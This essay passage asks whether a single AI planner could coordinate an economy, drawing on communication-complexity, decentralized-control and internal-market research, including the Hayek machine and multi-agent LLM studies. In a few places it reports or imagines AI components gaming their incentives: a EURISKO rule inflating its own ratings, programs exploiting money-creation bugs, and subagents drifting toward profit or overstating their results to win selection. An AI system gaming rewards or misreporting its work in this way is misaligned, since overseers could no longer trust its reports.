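Other cases take longer. In general, k rounds of this procedure with n people reduce the factor to about n^(1/(k+1)). For a million people, ignoring constants, the factor is 1,000 after one round, 100 after two and 10 after five.

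Dobzinski and colleagues use a kind of auction to come close to the best allocation. Every good starts with a price of zero. In each round, everyone who has nothing asks for one of the cheapest goods on their list, chosen at random. Each requested good goes to one of the people who asked for it, even if somebody else already had it, and its price rises by a small step δ. Nobody asks for a good once its price reaches 1.

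The number of rounds is proportional to log n, which is only about 20 for a million people (in base 2), and to 1/δ², where δ is the step size. Smaller steps give a better result but require more rounds. With a million people and steps of 0.1, the procedure as stated runs for about 4,000 rounds.

Later work shows how much of this interaction is necessary. Alon, Nisan and colleagues (2015), in *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction*, proved the first limit on what more than one round can achieve, and believed that about log n rounds were needed to come within a constant factor of the best result. Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah (2026), in *Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries*, find that slightly fewer rounds, about log n / log log n, are necessary, and are enough to serve almost half as many people as the best allocation would. For a million people that is about five rounds,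 again ignoring constants.

In their version, the planner sends each person a ranking of the goods, and the person replies with the first good on it that they would accept. Asking everyone 1,000 questions at once still leaves a factor of about 32. Asking five questions one after another reduces it to 10 or less, because the planner can use each set of answers to choose better questions.

These savings depend on randomness. If everyone follows a fixed rule, such as naming the first acceptable good in a catalog, many people may name the same one. Mehra and colleagues prove that without random choices, a planner that asks each person roughly one question per round needs about √n rounds for n people to come within a constant factor of the optimum, or about 1,000 rounds for a million people. An AI whose controllers were identical copies would have to give them different random numbers, or they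 might all keep asking for the same thing.

### What more bandwidth can fix

The limit on matching is not a serious obstacle for an AI. A million complete lists of a million bits each come to 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The centre could collect them all and work out the best allocation in a single round.

Bundles of goods are much harder to report on, because the value of one good may depend on which others come with it. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, point out that a full report on 30 items must value more than a billion bundles, and each additional item doubles that number. With 100 items, sending just one bit per bundle over a link that carries 10^15 bits per second would take about 40 million years.

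Shorter reports don't solve the problem if each person can send only one. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that with m goods, the planner's result may fall short of the best possible by a factor of nearly m^(1/4), or about 32 for a million goods, unless the reports are exponentially long. This holds even if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

In their hard case, each bidder has an exponentially long list of useful bundles. Almost all include goods that everybody else needs too, but the bidder can't tell which bundle is the exception. If bidders can exchange messages over many rounds, messages of reasonable length are enough to achieve at least half the best total value. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (Assadi, 2017) shows that the number of rounds has to grow with the number of goods, m, again at least about as fast as log m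 / log log m.

In production, however, two inputs are often worth more together than apart. A factory that makes solder from tin and copper has little use for either metal alone. If bundles of inputs can have any values at all, guaranteeing more than about 1/√m of the best possible total value, where m is the number of inputs, requires communication that grows exponentially with m, no matter how many rounds there are. This limit applies to markets as well as to central planners.

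A planner with real machines can copy the mine controller's software and data to the centre, an option the theorems do not cover. The long list in the proof has more entries than there are atoms in the mine, so a controller with a terabyte of memory can't store it. Whatever the controller knows about the value of its inputs must follow from a terabyte of software and data, which it can send to the centre in eight seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits per second. The centre can then query the copy for as many rounds as it needs without waiting for replies from the mine.

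Sending a million such copies over the faster link, at 10^15 bits per second, would take a little over two hours, and by then the mine might have flooded. So for an AI, the age of the information is a bigger problem than the amount, although the centre could keep its copies fairly current by asking only for changes.

### Prices without a market

The shadow prices in the tractor example proved that no better plan existed. Similarly, Nisan and Segal show that whenever a planner finds the best allocation by asking questions, the messages exchanged also reveal prices that support it, even if everyone is completely honest.

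Suppose a lathe could go to workshop A or workshop B, and the planner is sure from the messages so far that A should have it. If the lathe might still be worth as little as 5 to A and as much as 6 to B, the planner couldn't be sure. So the least it might be worth to A must be at least as high as the most it might be worth to B. Any number between the two is a price at which A would buy the lathe and B would not.

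With many goods, these prices may have to differ between recipients, and every bundle may need its own. Finding the exact best allocation then takes as much communication as sending a full report. But when goods are substitutes in a fairly strict sense, one price per good is enough. Hurwicz and others had already shown that in a textbook economy, with divisible goods and no start-up costs, no way of confirming that an allocation can't be improved needs less communication than ordinary prices.

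The planner can also manage with much less information if it accepts a slightly worse result. It may need a million numbers from one of the recipients to divide a million identical items perfectly, but if it only has to come within a chosen percentage of the best division, the number of bits it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

Dobzinski and colleagues present their results as support for Hayek. But they prove that asking several times can require far less communication than asking once, and a planner can also ask several times. They acknowledge this in a footnote about Lange's scheme, in which a board announces prices and managers respond. They write that such schemes "become indistinguishable from market mechanisms" in how they handle information, so they exclude them from the comparison.

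The theorems are therefore not evidence for having separate owners. In the model that Alon and colleagues use, everyone writes messages on a shared blackboard, and after the last round a central planner reads the board and decides who gets what. The people in the model follow instructions. A single AI that exchanged messages with its own controllers would get the same savings.

A center can even reduce the number of connections. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that n sites need n(n − 1) links if they all deal directly with one another, but only n if they report to a headquarters. For a million sites, a headquarters would reduce the number of links from about a trillion to a million, though few sites need to deal with every other site.

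Markets can also be difficult to use. In a short note, *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness*, Shalizi observes that the standard theory guarantees a market equilibrium only if people can trade every good for every possible future circumstance. Each trader would then have to follow an enormous number of prices. He suspects a trade-off between the difficulty of the centre's problem and the difficulty of taking part in so many markets, but calls the idea "seriously underbaked".

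### The speed of light

More bandwidth increases how much data arrives each second but doesn't make the first bit arrive sooner. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers per second. The last column of the table gives the one-way delay as it would seem to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human.

| Distance | One way | Round trip | One way, for the faster mind |
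|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 nanoseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Far side of the Earth (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 133 milliseconds | 19 hours |
| The Moon (384,000 km) | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 15 days |
| Mars at its nearest | 3.1 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 6 years |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 45 minutes | 43 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 4.2 million years |

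Published figures for Mars vary, partly because people confuse one-way and round-trip times. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a round trip of 4.3 to 21 minutes, but these are one-way times. SERC's *Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations* also gives 4.3 minutes, but as the time each way when Mars is 79 million kilometers away. NASA gives 4 to 24 minutes each way for distances of 35 to 250 million miles, but a signal would cover those distances in 3.1 to 22.4 minutes.

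A part has to decide for itself whenever it must react sooner than a message can reach the centre and a reply can return. The centre's thinking time adds to the delay, but a fast AI could make that negligible.

For most physical work on Earth, this rule requires very little local discretion. A mine takes minutes or hours to flood, and a center on the other side of the planet could turn on the spare pumps in about an eighth of a second. But if a short circuit will burn out a pump's motor within 50 milliseconds, only a controller within 7,500 kilometers can save it. In practice the controller must be closer, because signals in optical cables travel at about two thirds of the speed of light.

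Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name other cases where distance matters, such as automated trading, drones in combat and signals within a single chip. They add that a local controller may also be more dependable because links can fail. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy if transmission and processing become orders of magnitude faster.

That seems wrong about transmission delay. Capacity can grow by orders of magnitude, but signals in cables already travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, the greatest possible speed. Faster processing makes the problem worse, because conditions that depend on other machines' decisions will change more often while a message is on its way. A mind a million times faster than ours could do what would take us 37 hours of thinking while its question crossed the Earth and the answer came back. It would have reason to ask only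 if the centre knew something the mind couldn't work out in that time.

A fast AI could keep all its fast thinking in one building instead of spreading its decisions over the planet. A signal crosses 100 meters in a third of a microsecond, which would seem like a third of a second to the AI. Mines and factories would still change at their usual pace, so the center could usually keep up with them. Very fast thought is a good reason to keep computers close together, as long as the planner can power and cool them in one place.

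Beyond the Earth, the planner has less choice about whether to delegate. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along routes planned on Earth by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the distance makes it impossible to steer a rover in real time. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that by the time a new instruction arrives, the rover has already acted on the last one. Even a better planner on Earth couldn't react in time to a wheel slipping on Mars.

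Asking questions in rounds saves bandwidth, but each round adds a delay that grows with distance. Twenty rounds between opposite sides of the Earth take less than three seconds, and the 4,000 rounds of the auction take about nine minutes. When Mars is at its farthest, 20 rounds take 15 hours and 4,000 take about four months. With the nearest star, 20 rounds take 170 years. Over such distances, a planner would do better sending long reports or whole copies of controllers and letting each end act on what it has. The parts' values would also have a long time to drift. Whether one power could rule several stars at all is a separate question.

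### Acting apart with the same goal

The centre can avoid some delays by sending instructions in advance. For example, it can tell a mine's controller to start the spare pumps if the water passes a certain mark, and the controller can then act at once on its own information. But the right instruction for the mine may depend on what other controllers do in the meantime, and they will act on information that the mine's controller doesn't have.

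The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such situations in their theory of teams. In a team problem, the members want the same thing but know different facts, and the task is to find the set of rules, one for each member, that gives the best result on average. Nobody in a team has a reason to lie or shirk, so any loss comes only from missing information.

Suppose a mine and a solder factory share a power line that can supply only one of them at a time. If both switch on, the line trips and neither gets anything done. Power at the mine is worth 10 to the planner during a flood and 1 otherwise. Power at the factory is worth 8 when there is an urgent order and 2 otherwise. The mine floods half the time, and the factory independently has an urgent order half the time. Each site's controller can see only its own situation.

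A planner that could see both sites would give the line to the mine during floods and to the factory otherwise, for an average value of 7.5. If the controllers can't communicate in time and each switches on when its own need is high, the average is only 4.5, because a quarter of the time both switch on and the line trips.

The best rules are for the mine always to use the line and the factory never to use it, which gives an average value of 5.5. The factory then leaves urgent orders unfilled even when the mine is dry, because its controller can't tell that the mine is dry. A single bit from the mine, indicating whether it is flooding, would bring the average back to 7.5.

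Giving the two sites to separate owners would not improve on this. Two loyal controllers could follow any rules that two rivals with the same information could, so the best result for a team is always at least as good as the best for rivals. Rivals may also settle for something worse. If the factory's owner always switches on, the mine's owner gains nothing by switching on too, and the average value stays at 5. Delay is therefore a reason for the planner to let its parts act on their own information, but not to give them different goals.

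The members of a team also don't all need equal discretion. Shalizi's note includes a summary of work on two-person teams by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. They found that a centralized structure is better if one member has much better information and poor coordination does a lot of harm. For the power line, that could mean letting the mine's controller decide for both sites.

### The difficulty of planning for parts that cannot confer

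In the power line example, the planner can find the best rules by trying every combination, but this soon becomes impossible for larger problems. Suppose each controller gets one yes-or-no signal every minute for ten minutes, and after each signal it switches on or off, depending on everything it has seen so far. A complete rule has to cover 2,046 signal histories, so one controller has about 10^616 possible rules. The planner also has to choose the two controllers' rules together, since the best rule for one depends on the other's.

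Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how hard such problems are in general. They consider a world whose state changes partly by chance and partly because of what the controllers do. The controllers earn a shared reward at each step, and the planner has to decide whether any set of rules would earn at least a given total over a fixed number of steps.

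A single controller that always knows the full state of the world can plan in time polynomial in the number of states. Planning is probably much harder for a single controller with only partial information. For two controllers that share a goal but have different partial information, it is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solution can be checked in exponential time, where the solution may be exponentially long.

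This proves that no polynomial-time method can solve every such problem. Bernstein and colleagues add that any method will "most likely" take doubly exponential time in the worst case, though that remains a conjecture.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The environment shows each controller one position, and each must name a tile for it without knowing which position the other saw. They lose if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same correct tiling, for example because the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't match.

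To guarantee that they never lose, the controllers have to agree in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid. If the grid has about a million squares on each side, showing them their positions takes only 80 steps, but they have to plan about a trillion tiles. A single controller that could see both positions would need only two tiles that fit together, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to coordinate without communicating.

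This result is in some ways an argument against decentralization, since it implies that a planner should let its parts confer, or decide for them, whenever there is time. But the comparison makes central control look easier than it is, because the time needed to compute a central plan is polynomial in the number of states. A million machines that can each be on or off have 2^1,000,000 joint states, so even a fully informed planner could not list them all and would need shortcuts too.

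The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, but Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) that some of these limits hold even for approximate solutions. So even if a planner would accept a nearly optimal plan, no fast method can guarantee one for every problem.

But coordinating an economy may be easier than the worst case. The tiling puzzle is hard because any position on the grid may matter to any other, while a pump in Bolivia and an oven in Poland rarely affect each other within a second. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) describes much easier cases. In the simplest, each controller fully observes its own site, nothing at one site affects another, and the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each site. The planner can then solve a separate problem for each controller. The paper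 also gives polynomial-time methods for some less simple cases in which the controllers work toward a specific goal.

Other researchers settle for methods without guarantees. *MAA* (2012), which presents a search method for exact solutions, notes that several approximate methods can handle larger problems. These may work well in practice. The theorem means only that every fast method does badly on some problems.

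A planner can also simplify its problem by making its parts depend less on one another. It could build a second power line, keep a stock of tin at each factory or give each site a fixed allowance of power. Each of these uses resources that a perfectly coordinated system would save, but the controllers then need to know much less about each other. In the power line example, reserving the line for the mine sacrifices 2 of the possible 7.5, so a second line would be worth building if it cost less than 2.

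Goldman and Zilberstein note that cooperative agents can usually share everything they know before they start, even if they can't communicate later. An AI's controllers could therefore plan together, separate, and meet again when their information was too old. Until then, each could predict the others fairly well, especially if they were copies that had learned much the same things. Two copies with the same data and the same method would reach the same plan without communicating.

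The centre could also give each controller a simpler target, chosen so that their combined efforts come close to the shared goal. Goldman and Zilberstein describe several attempts to design such targets for learning agents, but report that some don't guarantee the agents will settle on a good joint plan. The planner would assign these targets because the full problem is too hard to solve, not because the controllers have different goals, and it could replace the targets when its next message arrived.

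## Whether a single mind would need competition inside itself

A planner whose parts all share its goal could still make them compete, much as a company might give two teams the same problem. One way is an internal market, in which the parts use prices, budgets and bidding while the planner keeps the power to change the rules. The parts don't need final goals of their own. A planner might want such a market if competition corrects mistakes that the planner could not find by thinking.

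### A fast planner and a slow test

Most firms in a market economy run their internal affairs by command. A cleaning company wins its contracts on the market, but it assigns floors to its janitors rather than auctioning them. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* discusses this puzzle using an image from Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars looks through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green, and might be surprised to hear people call this a market economy.

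Gwern calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares offers that firms have already come up with by planning. Firms plan with quick measures of success, such as the number of daily users, which can mislead them. Bankruptcy is a much slower and cruder measure, but a firm can't avoid it by making excuses. Similarly, a brain can plan in seconds, while natural selection takes generations to remove animals whose brains plan badly. In machine learning, a loss is a quantity that a system tries to minimize. Gwern calls the quick measure an inner loss and the slow one an outer loss.

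DeepMind used two levels of training in a system that learned to play capture the flag in a video game. Each of 30 players learned quickly from points for things like taking a flag, but a player could collect many points and still lose the match. After each set of matches, a second process replaced weak players with altered copies of better ones. It selected players only by whether they won, and it could change how much each kind of point counted for a player.

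Slow, real-world trials are useful because their errors average out. Suppose a planner's simulation of a new furnace overstates the yearly output by 5 tons every time it runs. Real furnaces vary, so a single trial is typically off by 50 tons in either direction, and the average of n trials is off by about 50/√n tons. The simulation is more accurate than the average of fewer than 100 trials, but the average of 10,000 trials is off by only about half a ton.

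Bankruptcy can't be used to test the plans of a planner that owns everything. Gwern thinks an economy without an outer loss, such as bankruptcy, ends up like the Soviet Union, and quotes Leon Trotsky's criticism of Soviet planners. Trotsky accepted that a mind able to follow every process in nature and society at once could draw up a faultless plan. He thought the bureaucracy wrongly imagined it had such a mind, and that it needed supply and demand to check its work. Gwern expects better planning to reduce the need for an outer loss, but expects some need to remain as long as the planner's own measures could lead it away from its real goal.

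Physical failures would still expose flaws in the planner's parts. A badly designed furnace cracks whether or not its owner has competitors, and the planner can replace the design with a better one. But nothing like natural selection or bankruptcy could correct the planner as a whole, because these work by removing some members of a population and leaving room for others, and there is only one planner. It could also waste half its tin for a century without failing at anything, because no rival would show it what the wasted tin could have made.

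Another possible test for an AI that serves people is whether they accept what it offers, but this works only while they can refuse. An AI with its own goal has to arrange its own tests, for example by letting its parts go bankrupt.

### The Hayek machine

In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built several learning systems on this principle and named them after Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version that starts with random programs and runs a long series of auctions for the right to act.

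1. Each program works out what its actions would do to the current state of the world, and estimates what the result would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
3. The new winner acts, collects any reward that follows, and receives the winning bid from the next auction.
4. A program with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting capital and takes about a tenth of its profits.
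5. Every program pays a small tax on the computing it uses. If its money falls below its starting capital, the system deletes it.

Suppose three programs act in turn after winning auctions with bids of 3, 5 and 8, and the last one earns a reward of 10. Their profits are 2, 3 and 2. The first program receives none of the reward directly, but it profits because it left the world in a state where the second program would pay it 5 for the right to act next. If it had left the world in a worse state, the next bid would have been lower. The auctions therefore assign credit to early steps without anyone having to judge them.

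Baum and Durdanovic tested the system on stacks of colored blocks. It had to copy the order of colors in one stack by moving blocks among three others, and received no reward until it finished. After about a week on an ordinary computer of the time, the best run solved almost 90 percent of problems with stacks of 200 blocks. The programs had specialized. A few removed wrong blocks, about a thousand added new ones, and others signaled that the job was done.

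The Hayek machine reached 200 blocks, while the rival methods never got past 8. Both results depended on a hand-written function that counted how many blocks were already right. Without it, the Hayek machine reached about 50 blocks and the rivals about 4. On Rubik's cube, the Hayek machine stopped improving when the cube was about half solved, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation.

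Machine learning has changed too much since 2000 for these results to show that bidding is the better method today. The neural networks in the comparison were tiny and received only the top five blocks of each stack as input. Much larger networks, combined with search, have since learned to solve fully scrambled Rubik's cubes.

Researchers returned to the idea when they could replace random code with language models. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a Hayek machine in which every program is the same language model with different instructions. Rich programs produce altered copies of their instructions, and corrected versions replace bankrupt programs. The programs could write only short answers, and at first they solved 15.9 percent of a set of mathematics problems. After training, the best run solved 57.0 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for the same model working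 alone without the length limit, but the average run solved only 43.9 percent. The economy clearly made weak programs more useful, but on this test it did not reliably beat a single model doing the whole job.

### Money that the parts cannot create

An internal market also needs protection from parts that gain resources without doing anything useful. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) gives an example from EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that tried to improve its own rules of thumb. The rules rated how interesting other rules were, and rules with high ratings got more computing time. One rule rose to the top of the ratings just by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others rated highly.

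Lenat's remedy was to protect some of the judging rules from change, but then those rules couldn't improve. Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that the parts can exchange but not create. Useless rules that paid one another would be no richer as a group, and the charge for computing would eventually bankrupt them all. New money would come only from funders outside the system, who would set the goal by paying for final results. Parts inside the market could invest in whichever other parts they expected to help.

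Software can enforce some rules better than a government can. Miller and Drexler pointed out that a program can make theft as impossible as traveling faster than light. They did not think a program could rule out fraud, because that would require understanding every promise one of its parts might make to another.

Baum and Durdanovic's system worked poorly without such protection. Whenever an error in their code let programs create money, the programs soon exploited it and stopped cooperating on the real problem. When a lower bidder could sometimes win an auction by chance, the system never solved stacks of more than six blocks. A planner could therefore ruin its own market by changing the rules carelessly.

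### Assigning credit without bidding

The planner may have a faster way to find out what each part contributes. Suppose an extra ton of tin allows it to make two more tons of solder, an extra ton of solder allows three more crates of circuit boards, and each crate is worth 5 to the planner. Working backward, a ton of solder is worth 15 and a ton of tin is worth 30. The planner can reward the mine's controller with 30 for each extra ton, without an auction. Each price follows the same rule:

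price of an input = extra output per unit of input × price of the output.

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, also applies this rule. It starts with the error in a network's final answer and works backward to find how much each number inside the network contributed. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) shows that stable market prices follow from the same calculation. It also shows that a market of programs can perform the same computation as any network of a common type, though the market would learn differently.

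The match between prices and backpropagation weakens the case for an internal market, since the rule holds however the planner arrives at the prices. The prices are the shadow prices of the planning problem, and a planner that can compute them can give every part the right reward. The only number it can't derive is the 5 for a crate of circuit boards, which comes from its own goal. A market would also need consumers or funders to supply that number.

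Working backward from results also makes better use of experience. Gwern cites a comparison on video games in which methods that used backpropagation needed a third to a tenth as many trials as an evolutionary method that looked only at final scores. Methods that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it can need even fewer. One learned to balance a pole in about 10 attempts, while standard methods without a model may fail to do it in 10,000. But that method needs so much computation that nobody can run it on much harder problems. A planner with enormous computing power would be less limited by this, so it could rely on planning in more cases than we can.

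Bidding does have one advantage, since it needs only results. To work backward, the planner must know how a small change in each input affects the output. It lacks this knowledge for a poorly understood furnace, and replacing a controller with a completely different design involves no small change. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that blindly trying out large numbers of programs is inefficient compared with backpropagation. They suggest using backpropagation by default and a market when a change to the structure looks worthwhile.

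The two methods can also work together. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), each agent keeps part of the value that comes back to it and passes the rest to the agent that acted before it. If the value is 10 and its bid is 0.6, it passes on 6 and keeps 4. The amount it keeps then guides the agent's ordinary training.

Large companies offer some evidence against internal markets. Gwern observes that technology firms use millions of variables to plan fleets of cars and whole data centers, and show little sign of moving toward internal markets. Exceptions include the Japanese company Disco, which charges its staff $100 an hour for conference rooms.

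This evidence is hard to apply to a planner that owns everything. Employees may manipulate an internal market for their own benefit, but loyal parts would not, so a planner might find such markets more useful than companies have. The planner would also find it harder to do without internal markets because, unlike a company, it could not look up outside prices and would not go bankrupt if it planned badly enough.

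### Variety as insurance

Even if the planner finds the best design for a controller, using that design everywhere may be unwise. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) discusses dangers that nobody has thought of, so nobody can estimate their probability. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from ordinary risk in 1921.

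Machine learning usually prepares for the future by what Lehman and colleagues call "anticipate-and-train". Engineers collect every situation they can think of, train one system on all of them and then release it. Evolution instead "diversifies and filters", producing many kinds of organism, each in effect a bet on what the future will be like. Zebra mussels evolved in Europe, crossed the Atlantic in ships' ballast tanks and thrived in the American Great Lakes, though nothing had prepared them for that environment.

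Lehman and colleagues also warn that copies fail together. If hundreds of self-driving cars run the same software, one strange weather condition could stop all of them on the same day. Tests on a single car would make the danger look much smaller than it is.

Suppose the planner's best controller produces 100 units a year at each of its mines, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that something unforeseen stops it working everywhere. Average output is 99 units per mine, but over a century there is a 63 percent chance of at least one year with no output at all. If the planner instead uses ten designs that average 97 units when working, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing independently of the others, average output falls to about 96. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is then one in 10^20. Using varied designs reduces average output by about 3 percent, which is worthwhile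 if losing every mine at once would ruin the planner.

Actual designs would not be fully independent, since all ten would come from the same planner and might share its mistakes. The planner also can't calculate the right amount of variety this precisely, because it doesn't know the 1 percent figure. But it has more reason than a single firm to protect itself with varied designs, because other firms can take over a failed firm's customers, while the planner has no replacement if it fails.

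Lehman and colleagues concede that large models trained in the usual way have proved useful in many situations nobody planned for, and that their weaknesses keep changing. They cite the ARC reasoning puzzles, which language models had until recently been unable to solve. A superintelligent planner would presumably anticipate far more than today's models do, but it would also change its world much faster and so face more new situations.

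However, the planner can maintain variety without competition. It can simply decide to keep ten designs in use, as a seed bank keeps old kinds of wheat. Competition may even reduce variety, because the winner of each contest takes over the losers' resources. A planner that wanted both would have to set aside some mines for designs that keep losing.

### Copying the winner and resetting budgets

A planner that runs an internal market can stop a contest, copy the winner to every site and give the losers new budgets, which separate owners would not accept. Some of these powers make its market work better than a real one, but others can destroy the information the market produces.

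A single planner's clearest advantage over competing companies is that it can copy a successful controller exactly. Gwern notes that companies differ and compete but can't reproduce. When a successful firm opens a new division, the division may have none of the qualities that made the firm successful, so good management spreads slowly.

Copies can also make an auction more accurate. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang et al., 2020) studied auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Such an auction can get stuck with the wrong winner. Suppose the right to act is worth 1 to one program and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids nothing. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid. If the first program had a copy that also bid 100, the winner would pay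 100 for something worth 1, and would soon learn to bid less. With copies of every program, the right to act goes to the program that can use it best, at a price equal to its full value to that program.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the price equals the full value of what is sold, the winner makes no profit, so real owners would never pay to take part or let a competitor copy their program. At the opposite extreme, a program with no competitors bids as little as it can, and the programs before it in the chain go unpaid. The paper therefore studies markets between these extremes, where programs differ enough to make some profit. A single planner doesn't need this compromise, because it can copy its parts freely and doesn't have to offer them a profit.

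The planner can also guarantee new ideas a trial. In the economy that Qi and colleagues built, each new program automatically bids slightly more than its strongest competitor the first time it can act, so it wins once and goes broke later if it is useless. After training, Qi and colleagues stop all payments and keep the surviving programs with their bids fixed. The planner can therefore keep using the results after the contest ends, but if the world changes, they will go out of date and the planner will have to restart the contest.

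Resetting budgets is more dangerous. Suppose a controller can spend 50 from its budget on a project that returns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one half. But if the controller expects the planner to refund half of any loss, it gains on average whenever the chance is above one third. At a 40 percent chance, the controller expects to gain 5 while the planner loses 10. The planner can then no longer tell from the bids which projects the controllers think are worthwhile. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a similar problem in socialist economies, where state firms expected the government to rescue them.

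This problem arises only if the controllers care about their budgets. A controller that cares only about the planner's goal would report its honest estimate without an auction. The results of physical trials don't depend on budgets either. So a contest that the planner can switch off can give it the same information as a real market, if the controllers are honest or the planner lets their losses stand while the contest runs.

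The planner must also act on what it learns. Gwern describes an attempt to create artificial pain for patients who had lost the ability to feel it. Gloves and socks with sensors warned the patients when they were about to injure themselves, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and then switched it back on.

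A planner could treat an internal market in the same way. It would be most tempted to stop a contest when its favorite project was losing, which is when the contest would be most useful. A rival owner would keep bidding against the project even if the planner objected. The planner could imitate this by giving some parts budgets that it can't withdraw for ten years, but it would give up some control.

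Gwern suggests that a superintelligent AI with perfect plans might not need pain. A planner that weighed evidence well would not ignore a losing contest just because it disliked the result. But it might sincerely believe the contest was flawed, and if its judgment was wrong, it would be using that same judgment to decide whether to accept the result.

### Whether the parts would come to seek budgets

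An internal market might also change the goals of its parts. Miller and Drexler argued that selection produces certain behavior whether or not anyone has the corresponding motive. Politicians who win votes stay in office, and agencies that expand their budgets come to dominate a government, even if everyone in them is public-spirited. Such an agency avoids doing its job too cheaply, because its budget would be cut.

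The programs in Baum's Hayek machine were probably too simple to want anything. Their money was a number that the system used to decide which of them to keep. The danger of value drift is greater when the parts can learn and plan, because a part trained to make a profit may adopt profit as a final goal. The planner would have caused that drift by choosing this method.

Parts that seek profit also have a reason to hide information. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, a program gains nothing by winning if it bids the full value of a job, so it bids less. In a standard textbook case, with values spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best bid with n bidders is (n − 1)/n of the value. With two bidders, a program would bid 30 for a job worth 60, and a planner that treated the bid as the job's value would underestimate it by half. With ten bidders, the bid would be 54.

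The planner could reduce the danger by separating the part that bids from the part that does the work. Gemp and colleagues do this for a practical reason, leaving their language models unchanged and training a small, separate network to set each bid, so only the small network learns to pursue profit. A planner could delete all such bidders when a contest ended. But it would keep the workers whose bidders had done well, so selection would still affect the workers. If a worker had helped its bidder win by making its own results look better than they were, the planner would copy that worker to every mine.

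## What today's teams of AI agents show

AI companies now run teams of agents, which are a closer model for the parts of an AI planner than ants, soldiers or brain emulations. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and take many steps toward a task without new instructions. The agents in a team are often copies of one model working on a common task, so they resemble a planner's parts more than human employees do. However, they are far less capable than a superintelligence, and their developers did not build them to be parts of one system.

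### When a team beats a single agent

Early teams of AI agents often disappointed their builders, and Cemri and colleagues tried to explain why in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they analyzed more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven popular software frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three groups of these failures. Some come from the design, for example when the agents' roles are unclear. Others arise between agents, whose objectives can conflict and whose understanding of the project can diverge. The rest occur because nobody checks the results properly.

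Cemri and colleagues thought better models alone would not fix these failures, since an organization of capable people can also fail if it has a bad structure. In an early version of the study, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarizes, they tried to improve the structure with clearer roles and different ways of directing the agents, but many failures remained.

Records of failure can't show whether a single agent would have done better with the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams directly. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, working either alone or in small teams. In an independent team, the agents had no contact, and a program joined their answers together. In a decentralized team, the agents debated with one another. In a centralized team,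 a lead agent divided up the work and combined the results. Teams and single agents had the same amount of computation, so a team that used more of it on conversation had less left for the task. The table gives the average success rate in percent for four of the tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 61 | 55 |
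| Web research | 32 | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Software repair | 52 | 51 | 49 | 44 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 33 | 17 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news, but crafting an object in the video game Minecraft is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and made the object. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent had useful work to do. Across all the tasks and types of team, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

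Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45 percent of a task's problems by itself. This suggests that more capable planners would gain less from splitting up. But these tests used only problems that a single agent could attempt, and no single agent today could attempt to run an economy.

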